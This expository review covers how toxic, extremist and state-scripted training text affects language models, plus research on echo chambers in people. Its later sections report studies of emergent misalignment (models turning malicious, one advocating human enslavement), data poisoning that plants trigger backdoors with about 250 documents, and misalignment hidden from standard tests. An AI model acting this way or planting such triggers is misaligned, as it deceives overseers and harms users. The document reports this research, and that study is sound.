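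Another cause, Waight and colleagues suggest, is that official text repeats its key ideas in the same words. They expect the most influence on a model to come from institutions that produce a lot of text, phrase their ideas consistently, and write in a language few others use. Each repetition of a sentence trains the model towards the same continuation, so the effects accumulate. When a hundred authors express an opinion in a hundred ways, the effects are less consistent and may partly cancel out.

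The memorization test offers some support. One might suspect that models complete official phrases easily because Chinese allows only one way to finish them. The team checked this by finding the ten-word openings in a sample of 9.5 million web documents and calculating the entropy of what came next:

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

Here p_i is the share of cases in which the opening continued in way i. Entropy is zero when an opening always continues in the same way, and rises as the continuations become more varied. Median entropy was 0.836 for the official openings and 0.002 for the ordinary ones. The official phrases were therefore harder to guess, yet the models completed them at least as often. Repetition in the training text is a likely reason.

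A small additional study looked at vaccine schedules, which health ministries also publish in fixed wording. When a country's schedule differed from the American one, GPT-4o gave the national recommendation in an estimated 8 percent of cases if 60 percent of the language's speakers lived there, and in almost 17 percent if 98 percent did. This supports the point about languages that few people outside one country write in. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fixed wording, because the study did not compare it with varied wording.

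There are also reasons to doubt that uniform phrasing explains the training result. The team removed duplicate articles before the experiment, so repetition of whole texts could not have caused the scripted news's effect, although stock phrases may still have recurred across articles. Reciting a slogan is different from giving a favourable answer to a new question. Varied wording might teach an opinion better, because the model would have to learn what the sentences have in common. The Chinese textbooks also worked about as well on students who had little reason to memorize them as on other students.

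Researchers could test the idea by writing the same favourable claims in fixed official phrases and in many different wordings, then training separate copies of a model on equal amounts of each. If the fixed phrases had the stronger effect, developers could reduce the influence of official text without judging anyone's politics, by removing repeated passages as well as repeated documents.

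## Raising the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent

Training a new model on every version of a mixture is affordable if the models are small. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, did this with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They trained one-billion-parameter Olmo models on mixtures containing 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent 4chan text, with two models using different random seeds for each mixture. They suspected that models trained on more toxic text would be easier to make polite afterwards.

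The posts came from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, which has a large far-right following. But Li and colleagues treated them only as toxic text and did not measure political leanings in the models' output.

### Why the clean text stayed the same

The experiment follows up a finding by Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, some of them on web text from which they had removed the most toxic documents. They scored toxicity with Perspective API, a widely used classifier for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on groups. The models trained on heavily filtered text produced the least toxic writing but were the worst at recognising toxicity. The strictest filter, which kept 61 percent of the text, also lowered scores on question-answering tests by an average of 2.7 percent.

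Some of that loss may have come from training on less text, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, but that probably wasn't the only cause. A filter that removed the 5 percent most toxic documents lowered question-answering scores by 0.7 percent, while an inverse filter that removed the 8 percent least toxic documents raised them by 1.7 percent. The inverse filter also produced the models best at recognising toxicity.

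Li and colleagues used the same clean text in every mixture, about 20 billion tokens from the C4 web corpus, and added varying amounts of 4chan posts. So if a model with more 4chan text did worse on a test, a shortage of clean text could not be the reason.

Models with more 4chan text also trained for longer, on up to 25.7 billion tokens. To check whether this affected the results, the team compared models trained on the same number of tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing would score 25 percent, scores ranged only from 31.2 percent with no 4chan text to 32.8 percent with a 20 percent share. C4 also contains some toxic language, so even the models with no 4chan text trained on some.

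### More toxic, but better at recognising toxicity

Li and colleagues measured toxicity by having the models continue 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts, and scoring the results with Perspective API. ToxiGen contains harmless and hostile statements about 13 groups, such as ethnic minorities and disabled people. Real Toxicity Prompts contains unfinished sentences meant to draw toxic continuations from GPT-2.

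Without any treatment, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose from 0 to 20 percent. This fits the prediction, drawn from research on people, that sustained exposure shifts what a model says. But it doesn't show whether the models' default voice changed. Many of the prompts are hostile, so the models may only have become better at continuing in an abusive speaker's voice. Testing the default voice would require scoring the harmless prompts separately.

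The models also became steadily better at judging whether a text was toxic. Li and colleagues looked for the source of this improvement in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. For each of the 384 heads, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that tries to separate toxic from harmless text using only that head's activations (the numbers it produces). On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model with 25 percent 4chan text than in the clean one, but the number of highly accurate heads, the ones that matter for steering, also grew.

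### After steering and other treatments

Steering changes a model's activations while it generates text. Li and colleagues shifted the activations of the 30 most useful heads away from the toxic direction, at three strengths. Because this can also make the model's writing worse in general, they measured its loss on ordinary web text. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

They also tried three other treatments: an instruction in the prompt to be respectful, supervised fine-tuning (further training on example conversations), and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The table compares the clean model with the one trained with 10 percent 4chan text. The toxicity scale runs from 0 to 100.

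| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: Real Toxicity Prompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: Real Toxicity Prompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
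| Strong steering | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, toxicity on ToxiGen was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10 percent of the training data. Toxicity rose at higher shares but stayed below that of the steered clean model.

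The figures for strong steering overstate the benefit. At a loss of 3.23, the steered 4chan model's perplexity had almost doubled, from about 14 to 25, so it was much worse at predicting ordinary text. A fairer comparison is between medium steering of the 4chan model and strong steering of the clean model, which do similar damage (losses of 2.85 and 2.88). With these treatments, the 4chan model was far less toxic than the clean model on ToxiGen (8.19 against 19.82) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.28 against 13.33). Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen texts, and if they took the steering directions from the same probes, that could explain why the benefit is larger and more reliable on ToxiGen.

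The DPO result is more convincing than the steering result. After DPO, the 4chan model was much less toxic than the clean one on both tests, and its loss was only 0.02 higher. DPO is also closer than steering to how developers make assistants. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model was also less toxic, but only by about two points.

After fine-tuning or DPO, toxicity scores were lowest with 10 percent 4chan text on Real Toxicity Prompts and 15 percent on ToxiGen. Two training runs per mixture are too few to identify the best share precisely, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find it by experimenting with their own models.

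The researchers also attacked the models with an automated search for text that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80 percent of the time on both models. With strong steering, it succeeded 46 percent of the time on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the 4chan model. With 200 requests, this difference between the models could be due to chance.

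### Why toxic text might make steering easier

The proposed explanation starts from the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. The further the activations lie along the direction for toxicity, the more strongly the model represents toxicity. When a model has more concepts (or "features") than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles to one another, so some overlap. This is called superposition.

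Li and colleagues suggest that a rare concept tends to share its direction with more common, unrelated ones. If toxic text is rare in the training data, steering the model away from toxicity therefore disturbs those other concepts too. With more toxic text, the model is more likely to represent toxicity in a separate direction, so steering should do less damage.

They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

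E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Entanglement is 0 if a feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another. The formula ignores the sign because changing one feature also changes a feature that points in the opposite direction. At an entanglement of 0.8, steering along one feature moves the activations 80 percent as far along its closest neighbour.

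With N features in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, a result known as the Welch bound limits how low entanglement can go. However the model arranges its features, the most entangled one must satisfy

E ≥ √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

For 12 features in 4 dimensions, this gives √(8 / (11 × 4)) = √0.182, or about 0.43.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a tiny network with those numbers. Its training text came from three artificial sources, each with its own four repeating sequences of symbols, for 12 features in total. One source began with much less text than the others, and the researchers gradually increased its share. Its features were more entangled at first, but their entanglement fell sharply as the share grew and levelled off near the average for the other features, about 0.8. That is well above 0.43, so the network did not arrange its features as efficiently as it could have.

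The levelling off may also explain why raising the share of 4chan text above 10 percent did not help. Once toxicity has a reasonably distinct direction, more examples make that direction only slightly more distinct, while the untreated model keeps getting more toxic. Li and colleagues do not establish the cause.

The evidence that this mechanism operates in the Olmo models is incomplete. Li and colleagues measured probe accuracy in them but not entanglement, and a concept can be easy to detect even if its direction overlaps with others. The losses in the table also don't fit the idea very well. If toxicity were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should have damaged its writing less, but strong steering raised its loss by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model. This comparison isn't decisive, because the same setting may have pushed one model harder than the other.

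Two other papers support parts of the chain. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that models form clearer linear representations of facts that appear more often in pretraining. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.64 between how accessible a concept is to a linear method and how well steering works on it. Both results are correlations, and neither concerns toxicity.

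### Other experiments with harmful text

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the 4chan experiment or a repeat with larger models. An exact repeat will soon be impossible because it would need Perspective API, whose last day is 31 December 2026 according to the service's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how heavily toxicity research has come to depend on the service. Later studies could still compare clean and 4chan models with another classifier, but their scores would not match the published ones.

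The closest independent support comes from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, taught them to refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken refusals. After this, a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 43.8 percent for one pretrained only on the safest text. Maini and colleagues attribute the higher rate to a lack of exposure to unsafe text, but their filter also removed much harmless information, a confound that Li and colleagues avoided.

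Keeping harmful material but changing its form worked better. When Maini and colleagues added rewritten versions that explained the dangers, compliance fell to 33.6 percent. Adding example refusals and moral lessons brought it to 20 percent, and marking unsafe passages with a special tag brought it to about 8 percent. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend the tagging idea by giving the model, during pretraining, a separate channel that describes the coming text. Their models were easier to steer than comparable open ones. Developers may therefore be able to mark harmful text and still benefit from it.

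Some studies instead support filtering. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models still lacked this knowledge after up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that training on bad text helps against unwanted tendencies, such as toxicity, but not against unwanted knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents. They call this speculation, but it would reconcile their results with those of Li and Maini.

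*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) offers a more specific explanation. Rathi and Radford removed medical words and phrases from the training text, then trained the model to refuse medical questions. It refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model did, without refusing ordinary questions more often. They think the task was easy because the model only had to detect words that were rare in its training text. Toxic text mostly uses ordinary words, so a model can't recognise it that way. Extremist argument also mostly uses ordinary political vocabulary, so a filter for it would probably have the same drawbacks as a toxicity filter.

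Filtering too widely can also make a model less accurate on harmless questions. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented a world of drugs and their effects, in which the only forbidden task was to name a drug that causes a given harm. When they removed just the sentences that did this, the model still answered 30.6 percent of harmful requests if an attacker wrote the first words of its reply, because it could work out the answer from drug warnings. Removing every mention of a harmful effect stopped nearly all such answers but cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73 to 54 percent.

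Toxic text can still be harmful in itself. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that removing every toxic sentence from the corpus reduced bias in very small models more than removing the same number of harmless sentences did. That agrees with the first row of the table, where the untreated 4chan model is worse. Later training can also make the original difference less important. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which concerns text about AI, found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training.

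### From toxic speech to ideology

The goal of detoxification is a toxicity score of zero, which is possible and which nearly everyone would accept. People don't agree on what counts as politically neutral, and steering a model away from one ideology might move it towards another. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that steerability develops at different times for different concepts, so the result for toxicity may not apply to political views.

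The models probably learned something about ideology from the 4chan posts. Li and colleagues listed the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxic direction in two of their models. "Jew" and "Jews" are on the list for the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text but not on the clean model's list. This suggests the model learned whom the board's users attack as well as how they write, although a list of 50 items is weak evidence. A questionnaire could have shown whether the model had also picked up the users' opinions, and whether steering against toxicity removed those opinions or only made the model express them more politely.

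The best share of 4chan text is also hard to apply to larger models. In this experiment, 10 percent was about 2.2 billion tokens. Dolma's estimated 1.5 billion tokens of extremist or hateful text come close to that amount, but they are only 0.05 percent of the corpus. A large corpus may already contain close to the best amount if the amount matters, but Dolma would need about 300 billion more tokens of such text if the share matters. Li and colleagues raised the share and the amount together, so their results don't show which one matters.

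Some evidence suggests that large models don't need the extra text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that Olmo 3 forms usable directions for personas such as "evil" within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, or about 13 billion tokens of its ordinary mixture. Directions from that early stage still steered the finished model. Partisan text is even less scarce, making up about 5 percent of documents in the corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined, so adding more would probably do little to improve a model's grasp of politics.

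The better argument for keeping some extremist text is that models need to recognise it, for example when they moderate a forum. Attempts to inoculate people against propaganda likewise assume that recognising it helps them resist it. Filters can also remove legitimate opinion. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of filters and safety classifiers, one annotator objected that removing a sentence would lose some political points of view.

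However, a model that recognizes a harmful request won't necessarily refuse it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined 138 models after further training on harmless data. In every model, a simple classifier could still identify harmful requests from the activations, even though the models had become less likely to refuse. The benefit of the 4chan text depends on a later treatment that such training can weaken. A developer who publishes a base model can't ensure that anyone applies the treatment, and without it the model with 10 percent 4chan text was more toxic on both tests.

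## How far the effect of a little harmful text spreads

The untreated 4chan models became steadily more toxic as the share of forum posts rose to 20 percent, or billions of tokens. Other researchers have changed a model's behaviour with a few hundred or a few thousand examples, sometimes on subjects the examples never mentioned. Most of them fine-tuned a finished assistant rather than pretraining a new model, so their results are less direct evidence about the pretraining mixture.

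### From insecure code to hostile answers

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and argued for enslaving humans. This spread of harmful behavior from a narrow task to unrelated ones is called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same result with bad advice on eight subjects. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect, so fine-tuning alone isn't the cause. A version of GPT-4o without safety training changed about as much as the ordinary one, which suggests bad advice does more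 than weaken a model's safety training.

How far a behaviour spreads is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models on unsafe or flattering answers in one domain and measured the same behaviour in others. They found that

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain and p_out is the rate in another domain. Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes 1. The slope β measures how much of a change in the training domain carries over to the other. With a β of 0.5, for example, a rise from 50 to 84 percent in medical advice might go with a rise from 16 to 31 percent in advice on home repairs.

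For unsafe advice on those two subjects, all five models fell close to the same line. Flattery spread almost completely, with similar rates inside and outside the training domain. Gentler training reduced the spread of unsafe advice only by weakening the behaviour in the training domain too. Changing only the last three layers of the model worked better because it lowered the line's slope. Nobody has fitted such a line for political stance, which might spread as readily as flattery or much less.

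Model size may also matter. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in models above 200 billion parameters but not in those below 70 billion. Other teams have produced emergent misalignment in much smaller models, so this can't be a firm limit.

### Villains in the training text

To explain the spread, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The feature that stood out among the 2.1 million responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features concerned sarcasm.

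Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including bad ones. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so training on such code strengthens that character, and the model then shows the character's other behaviour too. In the persona formula, p(z | c) rises for a malicious speaker even when the question is neutral. This may be only part of the explanation, because OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features weaken during the same training, and that strengthening some of them again can restore good behaviour.

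These characters presumably come from ordinary web text. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents from Olmo 3's corpus for those that most strongly activated such features in four other models. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination, and a lot of sarcasm, much of it in blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects. In Llama 3.1, they labelled the feature that caused the most misalignment "Propagandistic Praise". The search can't show that these documents created the features, but it suggests that even non-extremist political writing may contribute to the bad characters a model learns.

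### Holding an opinion and taking on an identity

The persona explanation has a parallel in the difference between holding one opinion and identifying with a movement. Someone can favour lower taxes and have nothing else in common with others who do, whereas someone who identifies with a movement often adopts its position on questions they had never considered, partly to belong. The two-pyramids model separates opinion from action, but it doesn't make this distinction.

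The closest equivalent in a model is a later experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that were individually harmless but together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The model then identified itself as Hitler and expressed extreme views that the answers did not contain. A filter that checked each answer separately would not have removed any of them.

However, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found that this model was just as likely to mention Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" It seems to have learned to bring up Hitler in any context, rather than to believe that it is Hitler. They also asked several fine-tuned models 175 clear questions, 20 times each, and counted incompatible answers. The model trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Current models from OpenAI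 and Anthropic took an average of 1.06 positions per question, weighted by how often each position appeared. The narrowly trained models were less consistent, and the worst took more than twice as many positions.

The comparison with human identity is only suggestive, because a model's new character may change from one answer to the next and can be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1 percent with about 120 examples of secure code, whereas some Germans who learned anti-Semitism as children kept it for sixty years.

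### Political answers and distance from the topic

The prediction from the Chinese textbooks was that changes would stay close to the subject of the text. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, partly supports this. The study trained models on liberal or conservative conversations, then tested them on direct political questions, on broader questions about their worldview, and on a task that measures gender bias. The shifts were weaker on tests less related to the training topic, but still appeared on the gender-bias task.

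In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with left- or right-leaning answers that were defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation. A grading model then scored answers on other subjects on a left-right scale from 0 to 1. The average answer moved 0.186 to the right after training on right-leaning answers and 0.168 to the left after training on left-leaning ones. Answers moved most on subjects with an obvious political side, such as criminal justice, and hardly moved on questions like whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing.

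In the same experiment, Gemma 3, a smaller model, shifted only 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. On an outside test based on American opinion surveys, even GPT-4.1 shifted by only a few hundredths.

Some answers became extreme, such as a claim that genes explain most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning model's extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that invited hard-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invited hard-left ones. Because extremity rose in both directions, this looks more like a greater tendency to go along with leading questions than a conversion to hard-right views.

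The direction of a shift is also hard to predict. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) expected a model fine-tuned to prefer coastal teams to become more liberal and one fine-tuned to prefer Southern teams to become more conservative. Both models' political answers changed, but mostly in similar ways and without a clear lean.

### Conversations spread further than documents

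All these examples were conversations in which the assistant itself gave the bad advice or the slanted answer. Pretraining text consists mostly of documents by other people, and their effect seems to spread less. The ICML study also trained models on invented factual documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. These documents changed the models' attitude on those subjects, but not on loosely related questions or in practical tasks.

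Vetter and colleagues similarly compared models fine-tuned on cleaned-up versions of the villainous web documents they found with models fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same material. The human-written text produced misaligned answers at most 4.6 percent of the time, and in that case about a third of all answers were incoherent. The synthetic pairs reached 10.4 percent with far less incoherence.

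This doesn't prove that the human-written text is harmless. An incoherent answer can't count as misaligned, so a model that mostly rambles gets a low misalignment score whatever it has learned. With the gentlest training, both kinds of text produced about 2 percent misaligned answers in the largest model. The difference appeared only with stronger training, when the human-written web text damaged the model's ability to answer coherently.

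This evidence suggests that extremist documents in a pretraining mixture may supply characters that a model can later adopt, but that pretraining on them is probably not enough to make the assistant adopt one.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Planting a behaviour makes it easier to test whether share or absolute amount matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 scattered documents designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents failed to plant the behaviour, but 250 succeeded at every model size.

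The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The smallest model trained on roughly 12 billion tokens in the standard set-up, so the planted text made up 0.0035 percent of its corpus. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which reduced the share to 0.00016 percent, less than a twentieth as much. In Olmo 3's mixture of 5.9 trillion tokens, 250 such documents would make up about 0.000007 percent, although nobody has tested whether they would still be enough.

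Dolma's estimated two million extremist or hateful documents are 8,000 times as many. It doesn't follow that they turn a model into an extremist, because a trigger differs from a general disposition. Suppose a model simply reproduced the frequencies in its training text. After a given context, it would continue in the harmful way with probability

p = n_h / (n_h + n_o)

where n_h is the number of harmful documents that contain the context and n_o the number of ordinary ones. A made-up trigger phrase appears in no ordinary document, so n_o is zero and p is 1, however large the corpus. A neutral question about immigration resembles a great many ordinary documents, and their number grows with the corpus. In that case, the share of harmful text among documents on the subject decides the outcome.

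The formula leaves out that real models need a minimum number of examples, as the failure with 100 documents shows, and that they generalize from one context to another. But it explains how the amount of text can matter for a planted trigger while its share of the training data matters for a default opinion. Extremist text probably falls somewhere between the two, because movements have slogans and code words that hardly anyone else uses. A few hundred documents might teach a model to continue such a slogan without changing its ordinary political answers, which would fit the prediction that brief exposure has very little effect.

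Souly and colleagues did not test whether the planted behaviour survives post-training. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a trigger that made the model switch from English to German. But during fine-tuning, mixing in 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000 made almost no difference to how well a trigger worked.

### Thresholds and dilution

Without a trigger, the share of harmful text often seems to matter, and raising it can have an abrupt effect. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) found that the amount a model learns from one source can jump suddenly as that source's share of the mixture rises or as the model gets larger. That study concerns facts, which a model has limited room to store, so its findings may not apply to opinions.

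Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers in sets of 6,000 examples and saw a threshold in behaviour. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75 percent. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5 percent, when the model still passed the misalignment test. Such a test can therefore miss the early part of a gradual change. Because the total stayed at 6,000, the share and the number of bad examples rose together, so this experiment can't separate their effects either.

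Adding harmless text does not reliably remove the slant. When Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat mixed the slanted economics answers with an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning model kept about half of its shift and still leaned left on all ten political and cultural topics. The right-leaning model kept a significant shift on only two. In the coherence study, similar mixing made the economics models as consistent as ordinary ones, though this result comes from only a few trials. Dilution may therefore make a model's slant smaller but more consistent.

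Harmless text can also hide misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models trained on a mixture of harmful and harmless text could behave well in standard tests and badly when a prompt resembled the harmful part of their training. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) used a deliberate trigger. As the proportion of harmless data rose from 0 to 50 percent, the rate of misaligned answers after the trigger fell only from 22.8 to 19.2 percent. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.5 percent.

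### Clean text that strengthens a hidden effect

In some cases, clean text makes the effect stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained small models on examples that had some connection with a trait and all shared a cue, such as a user's name. These examples had little effect alone, but when they were mixed with clean examples of the same kind that lacked the cue, the models learned to show the trait whenever the cue appeared.

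| What the model learned to do after the cue | Without clean examples | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Write like someone from the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Give misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

In the first two rows, the number of examples with the cue stayed the same. In the third, clean examples replaced four fifths of the harmful ones, and the rate still more than doubled. Without the cue, that model behaved about as well as it had before training.

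Clarke and colleagues suggest that contrast is the reason. If every example has both the cue and the same kind of task, the model can't tell which of them goes with the trait. Clean examples of the same task rule the task out. They describe this with a simple regression model, in which the fraction of the trait that appears after the cue is

L = 1 / (1 + b/n_p + b/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of examples with the cue and n_c is the number of clean ones. q ranges from 0, if the clean examples are unrelated to those with the cue, to 1, if they match them in everything but the cue and the trait. The constants a and b represent the model's resistance to change. With illustrative values of a = 50, b = 1,500 and n_p = 5,000, L is 3 percent without clean examples and 76 percent with 100,000 matching ones. Adding unrelated examples leaves L at 3 percent.

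As the amount of clean text grows, L approaches 1 / (1 + b/n_p), which depends on the number of harmful examples and not on their share of the text. Souly and colleagues found this pattern, but the formula is a rough hypothesis, and Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining.

If the same thing happens in pretraining, an ordinary corpus would already supply the contrast, since most pages on a political subject don't use a given movement's vocabulary. A developer who trained a model on extremist pages alone and saw little change could not assume the same pages would be harmless in the full mixture. The developer would also need to include the movement's vocabulary in the test questions, because the model's answers to neutral questions might not change at all.

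## One-sided reading in people and in models

Clean text can change how harmful text in the same corpus affects a model. Similarly, researchers have long studied whether a political message has more effect on people who rarely hear the other side.

In an echo chamber, people hear mostly opinions like their own. *Knowledge through social networks* traces the concern about echo chambers to homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people. If like-minded friends keep passing on messages they agree with, they may strengthen each other's existing beliefs.

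Arguments about echo chambers often conflate three claims: that many people live in them, that online platforms create them, and that they make people more extreme. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a whole village might vote the same way without the influence of online platforms, and this agreement might not make anyone's views more extreme.

### How one-sided a Facebook feed is

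The best figures on how many people are in echo chambers come from Facebook's own data. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) analysed what active adult US users saw in the summer of 2020. Meta, which owns Facebook, took part in the research, but the academics had the final say over the analysis. A classifier estimated each user's political leaning, and the leaning of pages and groups from their audiences.

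The median Facebook user got 50.4 percent of posts from like-minded sources, 14.7 percent from sources on the other side, and the rest from sources without a clear leaning. Only 20.6 percent of users got more than three quarters of their posts from like-minded sources, but Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the country, so that is nearly 48 million people.

These figures classify posts by the politics of whoever posted them, so a cousin's holiday photos count as like-minded content if the cousin shares the user's politics. Political posts made up 6.9 percent of what the median user saw. Extreme one-sidedness was somewhat more common among those posts, with 29 percent of users getting more than three quarters of them from like-minded sources.

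### Recommendations and subscriptions on YouTube

Claims that platforms create echo chambers often concern YouTube, whose recommendations supposedly lead viewers from mild videos to extreme ones. *Systematic review*, a 2022 overview, covers seven studies of extremist content on the site, six of which implicated the recommendation system. One found extremist videos within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism, but such paths matter only if people follow them.

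Some researchers test YouTube's recommendations with automated accounts that watch videos of a given slant and then follow the suggestions. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system* scored the slant of the suggestions from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). As the accounts followed more suggestions, the average score moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for the far-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for the far-right ones. The share of suggestions from conspiracy, alt-right and similar channels also grew but never exceeded 2.5 percent.

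Researchers can't learn what real viewers choose from automated accounts. One study in the 2022 overview tracked people with a browser plug-in and found that 9.2 percent had watched a video from an extremist channel. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* summarises work by Chen and colleagues, who found that viewers of such channels tended to subscribe to them already and to score higher on hostile sexism, a measure of resentment towards women. Other tracking research found that many views came from links on other websites.

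Self-selection therefore seems to explain most of this viewing, and probably much of the survey evidence on extremist material. Recommendations may still have introduced some people to a channel before they subscribed, and a study that starts after they subscribed would miss that.

### Experiments that changed the feed

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether one-sided feeds make people more extreme by randomly giving half of 23,377 Facebook users an altered feed. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election, this feed moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups further down.

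| Share of posts seen | Ordinary feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources without a clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts, from any source | 3.15% | 2.81% |

Surveys after the election measured eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. The altered feed had no measurable effect on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the data rule out effects of 0.12 or more. The effect also did not differ measurably between liberals and conservatives, or by how one-sided people's feeds had been at the start.

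The result is precise, but the change in political content was modest. People with the altered feed saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If the share of political posts among these was the same as in the median user's feed, only three or four were about politics. Participants also partly compensated by becoming more likely to react to, comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw, and less likely to do so with posts from the other side.

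In *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*, Bail and colleagues (2018) instead added opposing views to people's Twitter feeds. They paid Democrats and Republicans to spend a month following an account that reposted politicians and commentators from the other side. Republicans became more conservative, and Democrats became slightly more liberal, though the change among Democrats could be due to chance.

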